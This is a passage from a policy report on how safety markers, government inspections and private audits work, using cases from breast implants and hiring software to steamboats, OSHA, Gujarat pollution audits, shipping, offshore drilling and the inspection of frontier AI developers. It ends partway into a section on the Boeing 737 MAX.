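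TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the evidence before auditors arrived. After surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, French officials discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010 and stopped sales. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A British review concluded in 2012 that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, though it did not find that the gel was toxic. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

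Throughout the fraud, the mark applied to an approved design that PIP was not making. A notified body could have exposed this by opening a few finished implants and testing the gel, or by comparing gel purchases with implant sales. A company that sells 100,000 implants containing 300 grams of gel each needs 30 tonnes of gel. If it has bought only eight tonnes of the approved gel, most of the implants contain something else.

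In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. New EU rules adopted that year require unannounced audits of such manufacturers at least once every five years. The patients could do little to protect themselves, because a surgeon usually chose the brand and a woman who later learned of the fraud needed another operation to have the product removed.

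### CE marking for AI

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to carry the CE mark. The requirement, which was postponed this year, applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. It does not apply to general-purpose models as such, so the most capable models will carry a CE mark only as part of a high-risk system.

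Most providers of systems for listed uses will assess their own compliance. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose providers need an assessment by a notified body if they have not fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure.

The PIP problem is likely to be more common here, even among honest companies, because developers update software often. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but somebody must notice the change and decide whether it is substantial. A provider may also conclude that its system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, even though it serves a listed use. A customer who finds no mark may then be unable to tell a violation from a lawful exemption, a problem New York City has already had with hiring software.

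### Hiring software in New York

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers that use software to score or rank candidates. Since July 2023, they have had to commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, post the results online and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the software selects members of each group. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

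Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for these postings as a job applicant would, spending up to thirty minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers, including 14 reports and 12 notices among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city.

The search could not show that about 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one of them need an audit, and outsiders cannot see how either weighs the score. Some employers may also have used no such software, sent their notices by email or put an audit where the students did not find it.

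Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an observer cannot tell whether a missing notice is a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Bloomberg Government (2024) reported that the city's strict definition had let most employers conclude this.

The published audits were suspiciously good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer had good reason to hide a bad result, because the city could fine it at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for one continuing violation, whereas a published ratio of 0.7 could help applicants win a larger discrimination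 claim. If employers publish mainly favourable results, readers can learn little from them about hiring software in general.

Applicants could not do much with the information either. The students often failed to find any notice after clicking through seventeen or more pages. A diner who dislikes a restaurant's C grade can eat elsewhere, but an applicant who did find a notice had no general right to a human assessment, so refusing the software could mean giving up the job.

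That left enforcement dependent on complaints, and the city had received two in two years. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's efforts and in December 2025 called them "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports that only three of the auditors' twelve test calls to the city's helpline reached the right department. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

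The Comptroller's notice, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says officials had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. People who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to complain, so the absence of complaints was as uninformative as the absence of notices. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

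Better complaint handling will not settle who has to post an audit. The city could require every large employer to file a short statement each year that either attaches an audit or explains why the employer does not need one, and could publish the statements in a single register. A missing entry would then be a violation in itself, and officials could investigate false explanations.

### What a marker for frontier AI could show

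Developers of the most capable AI models already produce three things that might serve as markers, but none meets all five conditions. The first is a figure for the amount of computation used to train a model, which the law compares with a threshold. The second is the company's published safety framework, and the third is its published model reports, which describe what the company tested before a release and what it found.

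| Condition | Computing threshold | Safety framework | Model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the hazard | Loosely | Only if its limits are strict | Partly, for the dangers tested |
| Set by someone else | Law sets the number; the developer counts | No | Mostly no |
| Hard to fake | Fairly, if officials can see computing records | No | Not without access to the model |
| Seen at a decision | No | Rarely | By some business customers |
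| Viewers can refuse or report | Officials can act | Employees can report | Business customers can choose another model |

California's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of text) used in training. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds both thresholds.

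A training-compute threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers a law should cover, because large training runs are expensive and leave records of chips, electricity and cloud bills. But it is a poor measure of danger, since a developer can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and keep many of its abilities, and two models above the threshold may have very different safeguards. Treating the threshold as a safety mark would repeat the error of the lifeboat rules that applied to the Titanic, which set the number of boats by the ship's tonnage rather than by the number of people aboard.

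Outsiders could learn more from a safety framework, but it fails the second condition because the company sets its own limits. Outsiders can read the company's promise but can't see whether the company keeps it. Employees are better placed to see this, so protecting whistleblowers can make a published framework more useful, even though few people read it.

Model reports come closest to measuring the hazard, since they can include tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the company usually chooses the tests, decides which results to publish and writes the summary. New York's bias audits give some reason to expect companies not to publish unfavourable results. A report also describes the model at the time of testing, and the company may later change the model, its instructions or the filters that block dangerous requests.

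A more credible marker would make a narrower claim, such as that an approved outside body tested a particular version of a model on a given date, for a stated list of dangers and with particular safeguards switched on. A public register could hold these entries, and each would lapse if the developer made more than minor changes to the model. Every developer above the computing threshold would have to appear in the register, so a missing entry would be a sign of noncompliance.

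To stop a developer from testing one model and releasing another, the register could record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files. Changing even one number in those files would almost certainly change the code. Customers who use the model over the internet never receive its files, so they could not check the code themselves. An inspector would have to check it on the developer's computers. The inspector would also need to check the filters and instructions, because these can change how the model behaves without changing its files.

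Business customers, cloud companies and government buyers could refuse a model without a current entry, which would cost the developer money, as a C grade costs a restaurant. But many victims of a severe AI accident would never have chosen the model, so they would need more protection than customers' caution. An official with the power to stop a release could provide it. Even then, the entry would cover only the dangers on its list, as the load line covered only overloading, so a model could pass every listed test and still cause harm that nobody had thought to test for.

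## Government inspection

An inspector who visits a factory can order the owner to repair a dangerous machine. The visit may also teach managers something new, make them expect another visit, and warn other firms that hear about it. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) adds that an inspection may make people think about safety more. If inspections warn other firms as well as prompting repairs, a small inspectorate can protect many workers without visiting every dangerous workplace.

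### Steamboats

In the 1830s, steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries used high-pressure boilers, and some of their engineers had trained for only three months. Most boiler explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, but crews kept the fires burning to save time on departure. As the water level fell, the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal.

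In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed its first safety law that year. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why the law's inspections achieved so little. Local federal judges appointed inspectors to examine each boiler twice a year, but the law did not say what inspectors should look for. Their only income from the work was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. Even a careful inspector could not tell by looking whether a boiler would hold its pressure.

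The Act of 1852 replaced this system on passenger boats with a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, with inspectors paid by the government. Every year they had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which was capped at 110 pounds per square inch. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits under this test instead of exploding. Inspectors could also order changes at any time and license engineers and pilots. The act required a safety valve in a locked case so the crew could not tamper with it.

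To judge the two laws, Langlois and colleagues used estimates of explosions, deaths and miles travelled on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. They modelled the explosion rate per mile travelled as a function of the year, the average age of the boats, how crowded they were, and whether the 1852 law was in force. The rate was about 65% lower under that law than the other factors would predict. They also projected the earlier pattern forward to estimate what would have happened without the law. Multiplying their rates by the miles travelled gives these numbers:

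| Year | Actual explosions | Projected without the 1852 law |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 5 | 22 |
| 1854 | 10 | 19 |
| 1855 | 7 | 18 |
| 1856 | 3 | 17 |
| 1857 | 4 | 16 |
| 1858 | 5 | 15 |
| 1859 | 7 | 13 |
| 1860 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 47 | about 130 |

The gap between projected and actual explosions is widest at the start and narrows as the projected number falls. If the projection is right, the law prevented about eighty explosions in eight years, largely by speeding up an improvement already under way.

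Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the 1838 law, although the explosion rate was 55% lower in the five years after 1838 than in the five years before. The comparable fall around 1852 was 71%. The rate had been falling since the 1820s, and in their model, that trend accounts for the drop after 1838. They do not publish their estimate for the 1838 law, so a modest benefit remains possible.

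They were criticizing the historian John Burke, who in 1966 had described a failing unregulated system that gave way to increasingly enlightened federal regulation. Burke had good reason to be struck by the number of deaths, which one historian put at 3,270 nationwide between 1816 and 1848. But traffic was growing very fast, and each mile of travel was becoming safer long before 1852. Burke seems to have been right that the second law worked, but wrong if he thought boats would not have become safer without it.

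Better equipment may explain part of the drop after 1852. Just before the law passed, many boats had adopted a separate pump that could feed the boilers while the boat was stopped. Langlois and colleagues checked for an earlier decline by treating the law as if it had begun in 1848 or 1850, and found no significant drop from those dates. A better test is to compare passenger boats with boats that carried no passengers, which remained under the old inspection system. If the new inspections were responsible, explosions should have fallen more on passenger boats.

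Langlois and colleagues also suggest that federal research on boilers may have improved safety more than the inspection laws did. Experiments funded by the government in the 1830s showed, among other things, that boilers could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. In 1849, officials printed 10,000 copies of a report on the subject. The suggestion is plausible, but the statistical model does not test it.

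A competent inspectorate can still require the wrong device. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the Evans safety guard, which used an alloy that melted at a set temperature to warn of an overheating boiler. The Treasury Department, which ran the inspection service, had it fitted to hundreds of steamboats by 1855. The guard apparently worked badly. Engineers called it an "intolerable nuisance" and resented losing control of their machinery, and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s. Officials had treated the engineers' objections as a sign of incompetence, although the engineers had some knowledge of the boilers from working with them every day.

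### Random inspections in California

Steamboat inspectors visited every boat, so historians can only compare one period with another. Modern inspectors visit a small share of workplaces, so researchers can compare inspected workplaces with uninspected ones. But inspectors often go where someone has just been hurt, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. A simple comparison can therefore make a useless inspection look effective.

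From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency inspected some workplaces chosen at random from dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% relative to the comparison group. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2% to 18% for the number of injuries and 8% to 51% for their cost.

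The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that safety law requires employers to keep. Inspectors often tell firms to keep better logs, so the number of logged injuries can rise after a visit just because the firm records more of them.

Inspections are unlikely to have reduced employment by more than about half a percent. Levine reported in testimony to Congress that employment grew by 2.7% more at inspected firms, with a confidence interval from −0.5% to 5.8%. The interval for sales runs from −8.4% to 8.8%, so inspections could have reduced sales appreciably without the study detecting it. About 4% of inspected firms and 6% of the others closed by 2006, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

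Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial, but the US Labor Department's research clearinghouse, CLEAR, disagreed and rated its causal evidence as moderate. California had chosen the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it drew from, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which is reassuring, but matching cannot rule out every hidden difference.

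Levine also told Congress that an inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of this is compensation costs. The rest is based on a survey of business executives, who estimated that the indirect costs of an injury, such as lost production, are two to five times the direct costs. The $33,000 figure is more reliable, and it would still justify an inspection that costs a few thousand dollars.

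### The federal trial

Federal OSHA later provided a better experiment. Every year it surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries and listed about 10,500 with the highest injury rates. Many local offices could not inspect every workplace on their lists, so OSHA's software chose which ones to inspect at random. This time researchers knew which workplaces had not been chosen.

Arnold Ventures, which helped pay for the study, summarises the main results for 13,251 workplaces that entered the draw between 2001 and 2010. Those chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, counting the year they were chosen and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, so the effect of an actual inspection was a reduction of about 4%. If inspections did nothing, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the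 time, which is just outside the usual standard for significance. The study found no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival.

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, the same researchers (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) report a larger estimate, concluding that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, or 2.4 fewer injuries. The estimates differ partly because many workplaces not chosen in one draw were inspected later, which makes the two groups more alike. By the end of the period, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others. The gap in inspection rates averaged about 50 percentage points over the five years. Being chosen reduced injuries by about 3.5%, so the effect of an inspection is roughly 7% (3.5% divided by 0.5).

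The federal trial therefore makes the direction of the California result more believable but its size less certain. The federal estimates suggest a drop of roughly 4 to 9%. They don't confirm the 26% fall in costs, because the trial did not measure costs. The California sample consisted of single-site firms with an average of 34 employees, whereas OSHA mostly surveyed sites with at least 40. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) report that inspections with penalties had an effect at smaller workplaces, especially those without a union, but they found no effect at sites with more than 250 workers. Perhaps large companies already employ safety managers who know most of what an inspector would tell them.

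The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016), a separate study, found no significant effects from either inspections or letters warning firms about their injury rates. Its trial covered only 2,520 worksites, so it could easily miss an effect of a few percent. The result is evidence against a large benefit, but not against the modest one that the bigger trial found.

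### Do inspections warn other firms?

An inspection has some effect beyond the workplace inspected, but apparently only within the same company. In a 2017 study of the same federal programme, Johnson and colleagues found that one additional inspection reduced serious injuries at the company's other sites by 2.2% over four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same region. Companies have a legal reason to apply an inspection's findings at their other sites, because OSHA can treat a violation as a repeat offence if another of the company's sites has broken the same rule in the past three years. Injuries also fell slightly at neighbouring sites owned by other firms, but this drop could have been due to chance.

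In the online appendix to their 2023 paper, Johnson and colleagues test whether the threat of inspection makes workplaces safer. A workplace whose injury rate was just high enough for OSHA's list was about 30 percentage points more likely to be inspected than one just below the cutoff. But among workplaces that were not inspected, they found no difference in later injuries between those just above the cutoff and those just below it.

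This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it appears. OSHA did not tell workplaces that they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced, and the cutoff usually changed from year to year, so managers could hardly respond to the threat of inspection. Making the threat known, through publicity or larger fines, might work better.

### Choosing which workplaces to visit

If inspections mostly benefit the workplaces inspected, the choice of workplace matters a great deal. OSHA ranked workplaces mainly by their injury rate two years earlier. That rate is unreliable because it may reflect one unlucky year, and because a high rate at a small site can mean very few injuries. A plant with 50 workers and 12 injuries a year per 100 workers has six injuries a year, while a plant with 1,000 workers and a rate of 7 has seventy. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries at either plant,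 it prevents about half an injury a year at the first and six at the second, but OSHA would have ranked the first one higher.

Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how many more injuries OSHA could have prevented by choosing different workplaces to inspect. If it had inspected those where a visit was likely to prevent the most injuries, it could have prevented up to twice as many. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well, without OSHA needing to know where inspections work best. Either rule could have been worth as much as $850 million over the decade. These estimates come from simulations, however, and firms might change how they report injuries if an agency adopted such a rule. Under the old system, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that firms had adjusted their figures to stay just below the cutoffs.

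The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried using machine learning to predict which hazardous waste sites are likely to break the rules. The E&E Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning* reports that these predictions led inspectors to 82% more violations at no extra cost. Some violations are trivial, so this figure doesn't measure any reduction in damage from the waste.

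Agencies usually have more unsafe workplaces than they can visit. The Labor Department's inspector general found in an audit that OSHA did not inspect 84% of the workplaces on its annual list, according to Workforce Bulletin's *OIG Recommends Changes to OSHA's Site Specific Targeting Program*. The audit also found that the targeting programme left out more than a quarter of the worksites that reported high rates of injury and illness. In a later audit, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2016) noted again that OSHA had not targeted some of the country's highest-risk industries.

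### Extra inspections in India

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution regulator had strict rules and could close a factory or cut off its electricity, but it had too few qualified inspectors. Its staff decided which factories to visit. Reformers might reasonably distrust this discretion, because officials could use it to avoid inspecting their friends' factories.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested the obvious remedy of more visits and less discretion. They worked with the regulator on a sample of 960 plants, 481 of which received extra inspections. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, each of the 481 had one guaranteed visit in the first quarter and a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, or about three extra visits a year on average. The regulator could not choose which plants in the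 group received these visits.

Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that the extra visits more than doubled the rate of inspection, and that the regulator cited more than twice as many of these plants for violations. Yet compliance improved only slightly, so a government that judged the programme by inspections and citations would have overestimated its effect.

The explanation is that the regulator already concentrated its inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Under its usual practice, these might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. It also reserved costly punishments for extreme polluters. According to Duflo and colleagues, a random visit was less likely to find one of these polluters and cost the plant about half as much as an ordinary visit.

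Suppose, for example, that one plant in ten is an extreme polluter and the regulator will act only against those. If officials use local knowledge to choose which plants to visit, and half of their visits are to extreme polluters, 100 visits lead to action against 50 plants. With 100 random visits, the regulator would act against about 10. The other 90 visits may produce many citations, but a citation that carries no penalty gives an owner little reason to run his treatment equipment.

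Duflo and colleagues estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment directly measured the weak effect of the extra visits, but the threefold figure depends on a model that assumes officials choose plants to reduce pollution as much as possible. Officials who took bribes would fit that assumption badly. The study also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, so its choices were good only compared with random ones.

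The American results are consistent with this. OSHA chose at random among workplaces it had already singled out for their injury rates, and California chose at random among firms in dangerous industries, so the random visits were likely to find something worth fixing. Inspectors do best to choose most of their visits using what they know, but a small random share is still useful because it can reveal problems they had no reason to suspect and lets outsiders measure whether visits work.

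### Port state control

The country where a ship is registered, known as its flag state, has the main duty to enforce safety rules on it. Some owners choose a flag state that checks very little. As a second check, countries can inspect foreign ships that enter their ports, which is called port state control. Britain had detained dangerous foreign ships since the 1870s, but an owner could avoid a strict country by using its neighbour's ports. In 1982 a group of European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, under which they inspect ships to a common standard and share the results. Canada later joined, and other regions have similar agreements.

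Since 2011, members of the Paris agreement have used a risk score to decide when a ship is due for inspection. A bulk carrier gets two points for its type and one more if it is over twelve years old. It gets two points if its operator has a poor record and up to two if its flag has one. Past faults and detentions add more. A ship with five points is high-risk, so a fifteen-year-old bulk carrier with a poor operator qualifies even if its flag has a good record. Officials inspect high-risk ships about every six months, but may wait two or three years between inspections of low-risk ones. They can also board a ship early, whatever its score, if its pilot or crew reports a problem.

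If an inspector finds a serious fault, the port can detain the ship until the owner repairs it. Countries in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on port state control carry out about 17,000 inspections a year, and roughly 4% of them lead to detention. Detention is expensive even without a fine, and a ship that is detained repeatedly can lose access to all the region's ports.

The authorities also publish a ranking of flags, long known as the white, grey and black lists. The method allows for luck. It treats a detention rate of 7% over three years as normal and asks whether a flag's record differs from this by more than chance would explain. For a flag with N inspections, the limits are:

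0.07N ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93))

With 100 inspections, the limits are 11.7 and 2.3 detentions, so a flag with twelve detentions goes on the black list and one with two goes on the white list. With 1,000 inspections, the limits are 83.8 and 56.2. A 9% detention rate would therefore put a flag with 1,000 inspections on the black list but leave one with 100 in the grey area. A flag with thirty inspections cannot reach the white list even with no detentions.

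Under the ranking, one owner's neglect hurts other owners, since a bad flag raises the score of every ship registered under it. This gives responsible owners a reason to leave and the flag state a reason to expel its worst ships. But an expelled owner can register elsewhere, which improves the old flag's record without making any ship safer. Detentions also depend on which ships inspectors choose and how strict they are. The lists are a useful guide to compliance, but they cannot show how many shipwrecks the system prevents.

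### The offshore oil regulator

Inspectors need a legal right to see what they are inspecting, the expertise to understand it, enough colleagues to cover the industry, and independence from the firms. The US Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling until 2010, had the legal right but was short of expertise, staff and independence. In April 2010, one of its inspectors visited the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon in the Gulf of Mexico and recorded no violations. Later that month, on 20 April, gas from a BP well exploded on the rig, killing eleven workers, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

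The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 offshore facilities in the Gulf, or one for every 55 facilities. On the Pacific coast it had five inspectors for 23. Since the 1980s the industry had moved into far deeper water, where wells are harder to control, but the agency's resources had not kept up. Inspectors learned mostly on the job and did not have to pass an exam, and oil companies could pay good engineers much more than the agency could.

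The agency also sold drilling leases and collected royalties worth billions of dollars a year, so stricter safety rules could conflict with its interest in revenue. The Interior Department's inspector general found that some staff in a Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and tickets to sporting events from companies. One inspector examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with the company.

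More inspectors probably would not have prevented the disaster. Hours before the explosion, the crew ran a negative pressure test, reducing the pressure in the well to see whether its cement seal would hold. They misread the result and went ahead. An inspector who visited once a month was unlikely to be there that day, and even one who was there would have had no standard to enforce, because federal rules did not require the test or say how to judge it.

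The agency's lack of expertise did more damage than the small number of inspection visits. Engineers who understood deepwater wells could have written a rule for the test and asked for proof that the emergency valve on the seabed could cut the pipe and seal the well. The gifts and job offers were disgraceful, but nobody has shown that they led an inspector to overlook a fault on this rig. After the spill, the government abolished the agency and split its responsibilities for leasing, royalties and safety among three bodies.

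### Inspecting AI developers

The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the EU's AI Office come closest to being inspectorates for frontier AI. Only the AI Office can legally demand access to a model. The two national bodies mainly test models that developers agree to share.

The British institute belongs to the government's science department. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, unusually many for a body with no power to compel anyone. Developers have let it test models before release, sometimes with safeguards switched off so that its staff can see what the underlying model can do.

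The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 allowing it to test their models before and after release. It has had far less money than the British institute, starting with about $10 million from Congress in 2024.

Voluntary access can produce useful results. In 2025 the American centre tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. An intruder who combined them with another attack could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one working day. The inspection gave OpenAI free expert advice, which a developer has good reason to accept. Voluntary access is harder to rely on when a finding would delay a profitable release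 for months. Neither national institute could order the company to wait, and one that published too many unwelcome findings might lose its access to the next model.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and can demand documents and evaluate models. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also worked on research policy, promoting the use of AI and other parts of the law. A minority of them were specialists who could test a frontier model.

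These numbers are small for a government inspectorate, but there are only a dozen or so frontier developers, compared with thousands of oil platforms. Lack of expertise is the more serious constraint. The people best able to find dangerous flaws in frontier models can usually earn several times a government salary at the companies that build them, as petroleum engineers could in 2010. All three bodies also belong to departments that are supposed to help the AI industry grow. This conflict is milder than the oil regulator's, since none of them depends on royalties from the industry, but it gives ministers a reason to prefer inspectors who do not delay releases.

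## Private auditors and certifiers

Governments often let private bodies check compliance because inspectors cannot visit every site. Gujarat's pollution regulator, for example, is responsible for about 20,000 plants. Britain used private checking when it allowed Lloyd's Register to assign load lines. Private auditors may also know a technical subject better than officials do, and can usually hire faster when an industry grows or changes.

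The weakness of private auditing is that the audited firm usually chooses and pays its auditor, as the breast implant maker PIP did. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $5,000 a year from each of twenty clients and expects to keep them for three years. If it reports honestly that a client is breaking the law and that client leaves, the auditor loses $15,000. If it files a false report and the regulator finds out, it loses its licence and all twenty clients, worth $300,000. Lying is therefore more profitable if the chance of being caught is below 5%. But if word spreads that the auditor is strict and half its clients leave, honesty costs it $150,000, and lying is more profitable if the chance of being caught is below 50%.

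### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court set up a system of private audits because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Each high-risk plant had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

Some auditors probably skipped measurements, despite rules that looked strict. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Under the rules, each audit team needed qualified engineers and scientists and could audit at most fifteen plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for false reports.

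In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Plants in the new system had to accept an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor.

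In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000.

To find out how honest the old system was, the colleges also repeated readings at some of its plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat readings found that only 41% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to put it just below the limit, where it shows compliance without looking too good.

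Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, when about 56% actually were. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors choosing to join the new system cannot explain the improvement.

Pollution also fell, though the size of the drop is less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants. (The standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, although Duflo and colleagues had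 good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest punishments for them. Over 70% of its actions against pollution at more than ten times the limit were warnings of closure or orders to cut off power, compared with fewer than 10% for plants less than 50% over the limit. Those plants could still expect to avoid punishment.

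Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. The cost figure leaves out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution, and the benefit figure depends on uncertain estimates of pollution damage.

### Which part of the new system worked?

The experiment tested the new system as a whole, so it cannot measure the effect of each part. There is some separate evidence about the bonuses. When they began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no such jump at the other plants. But the researchers had also shown auditors how accurate their first-year readings were, which may have contributed to the jump.

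The evidence for the repeat checks is more tentative. Late in the second year, auditors reported more accurately at plants in the old system if one of their clients had recently had a repeat check. They may have realised that their work at any plant could be checked.

Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results. Audit firms that worked under both systems could have spent the extra money on better work at all their plants, yet their reports were less truthful for plants under the old system. Auditors still needed enough money to cover the cost of taking measurements, which the old price often did not.

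The data don't separate the effect of random assignment from that of central payment, but the earlier example suggests why both could matter. If an auditor may lose half its clients by being strict, it needs to face a 50% chance of being caught lying before honesty is more profitable, so a 20% chance of a repeat check would not be enough. If someone else assigns the clients and pays for the audits, an honest auditor loses no business, and even a small chance of being caught can deter lying. Copying only the cheapest part of the package would therefore be risky.

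The experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with auditors. Results may also differ in industries where an auditor takes years to learn a client's business. A regulator could assign auditors in those industries for several years at a time.

### Who is on the audit team

Many Western brands have auditors check working conditions in the foreign factories that supply them. No regulator supervises most of these audits, but the auditors face similar pressures. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits to find out which audit teams reported the most violations.

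Audit teams reported fewer violations if a member had visited the factory before, if they had less training or experience, or if they were all men. They also reported fewer when the factory paid for the audit rather than the brand it supplied, which fits the evidence from Gujarat.

Auditors who are familiar with a factory may become lenient, or may stop noticing problems they have seen before. Rotating individual auditors would help in either case, although a newcomer needs time to learn where a factory's problems are likely to be. Mixed-gender teams may find more problems because some women will discuss harassment or pregnancy tests only with another woman, but the audit records cannot confirm this explanation.

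The study was observational, so some of these differences could arise because auditing companies send stronger teams to worse factories. Nobody repeated the audits to check which teams were right. Still, well-trained auditors seem unlikely to invent violations. When a brand compares two factories by their number of violations, the difference may partly reflect who audited them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

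American aviation law allows a manufacturer's own employees to check its designs on the government's behalf. From 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let a unit of Boeing employees approve much of the company's work. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw the unit, which had about 1,500 members. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for Boeing's new 737 MAX.

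The aircraft had a program called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing first described it to the FAA as working only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moving the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. One faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

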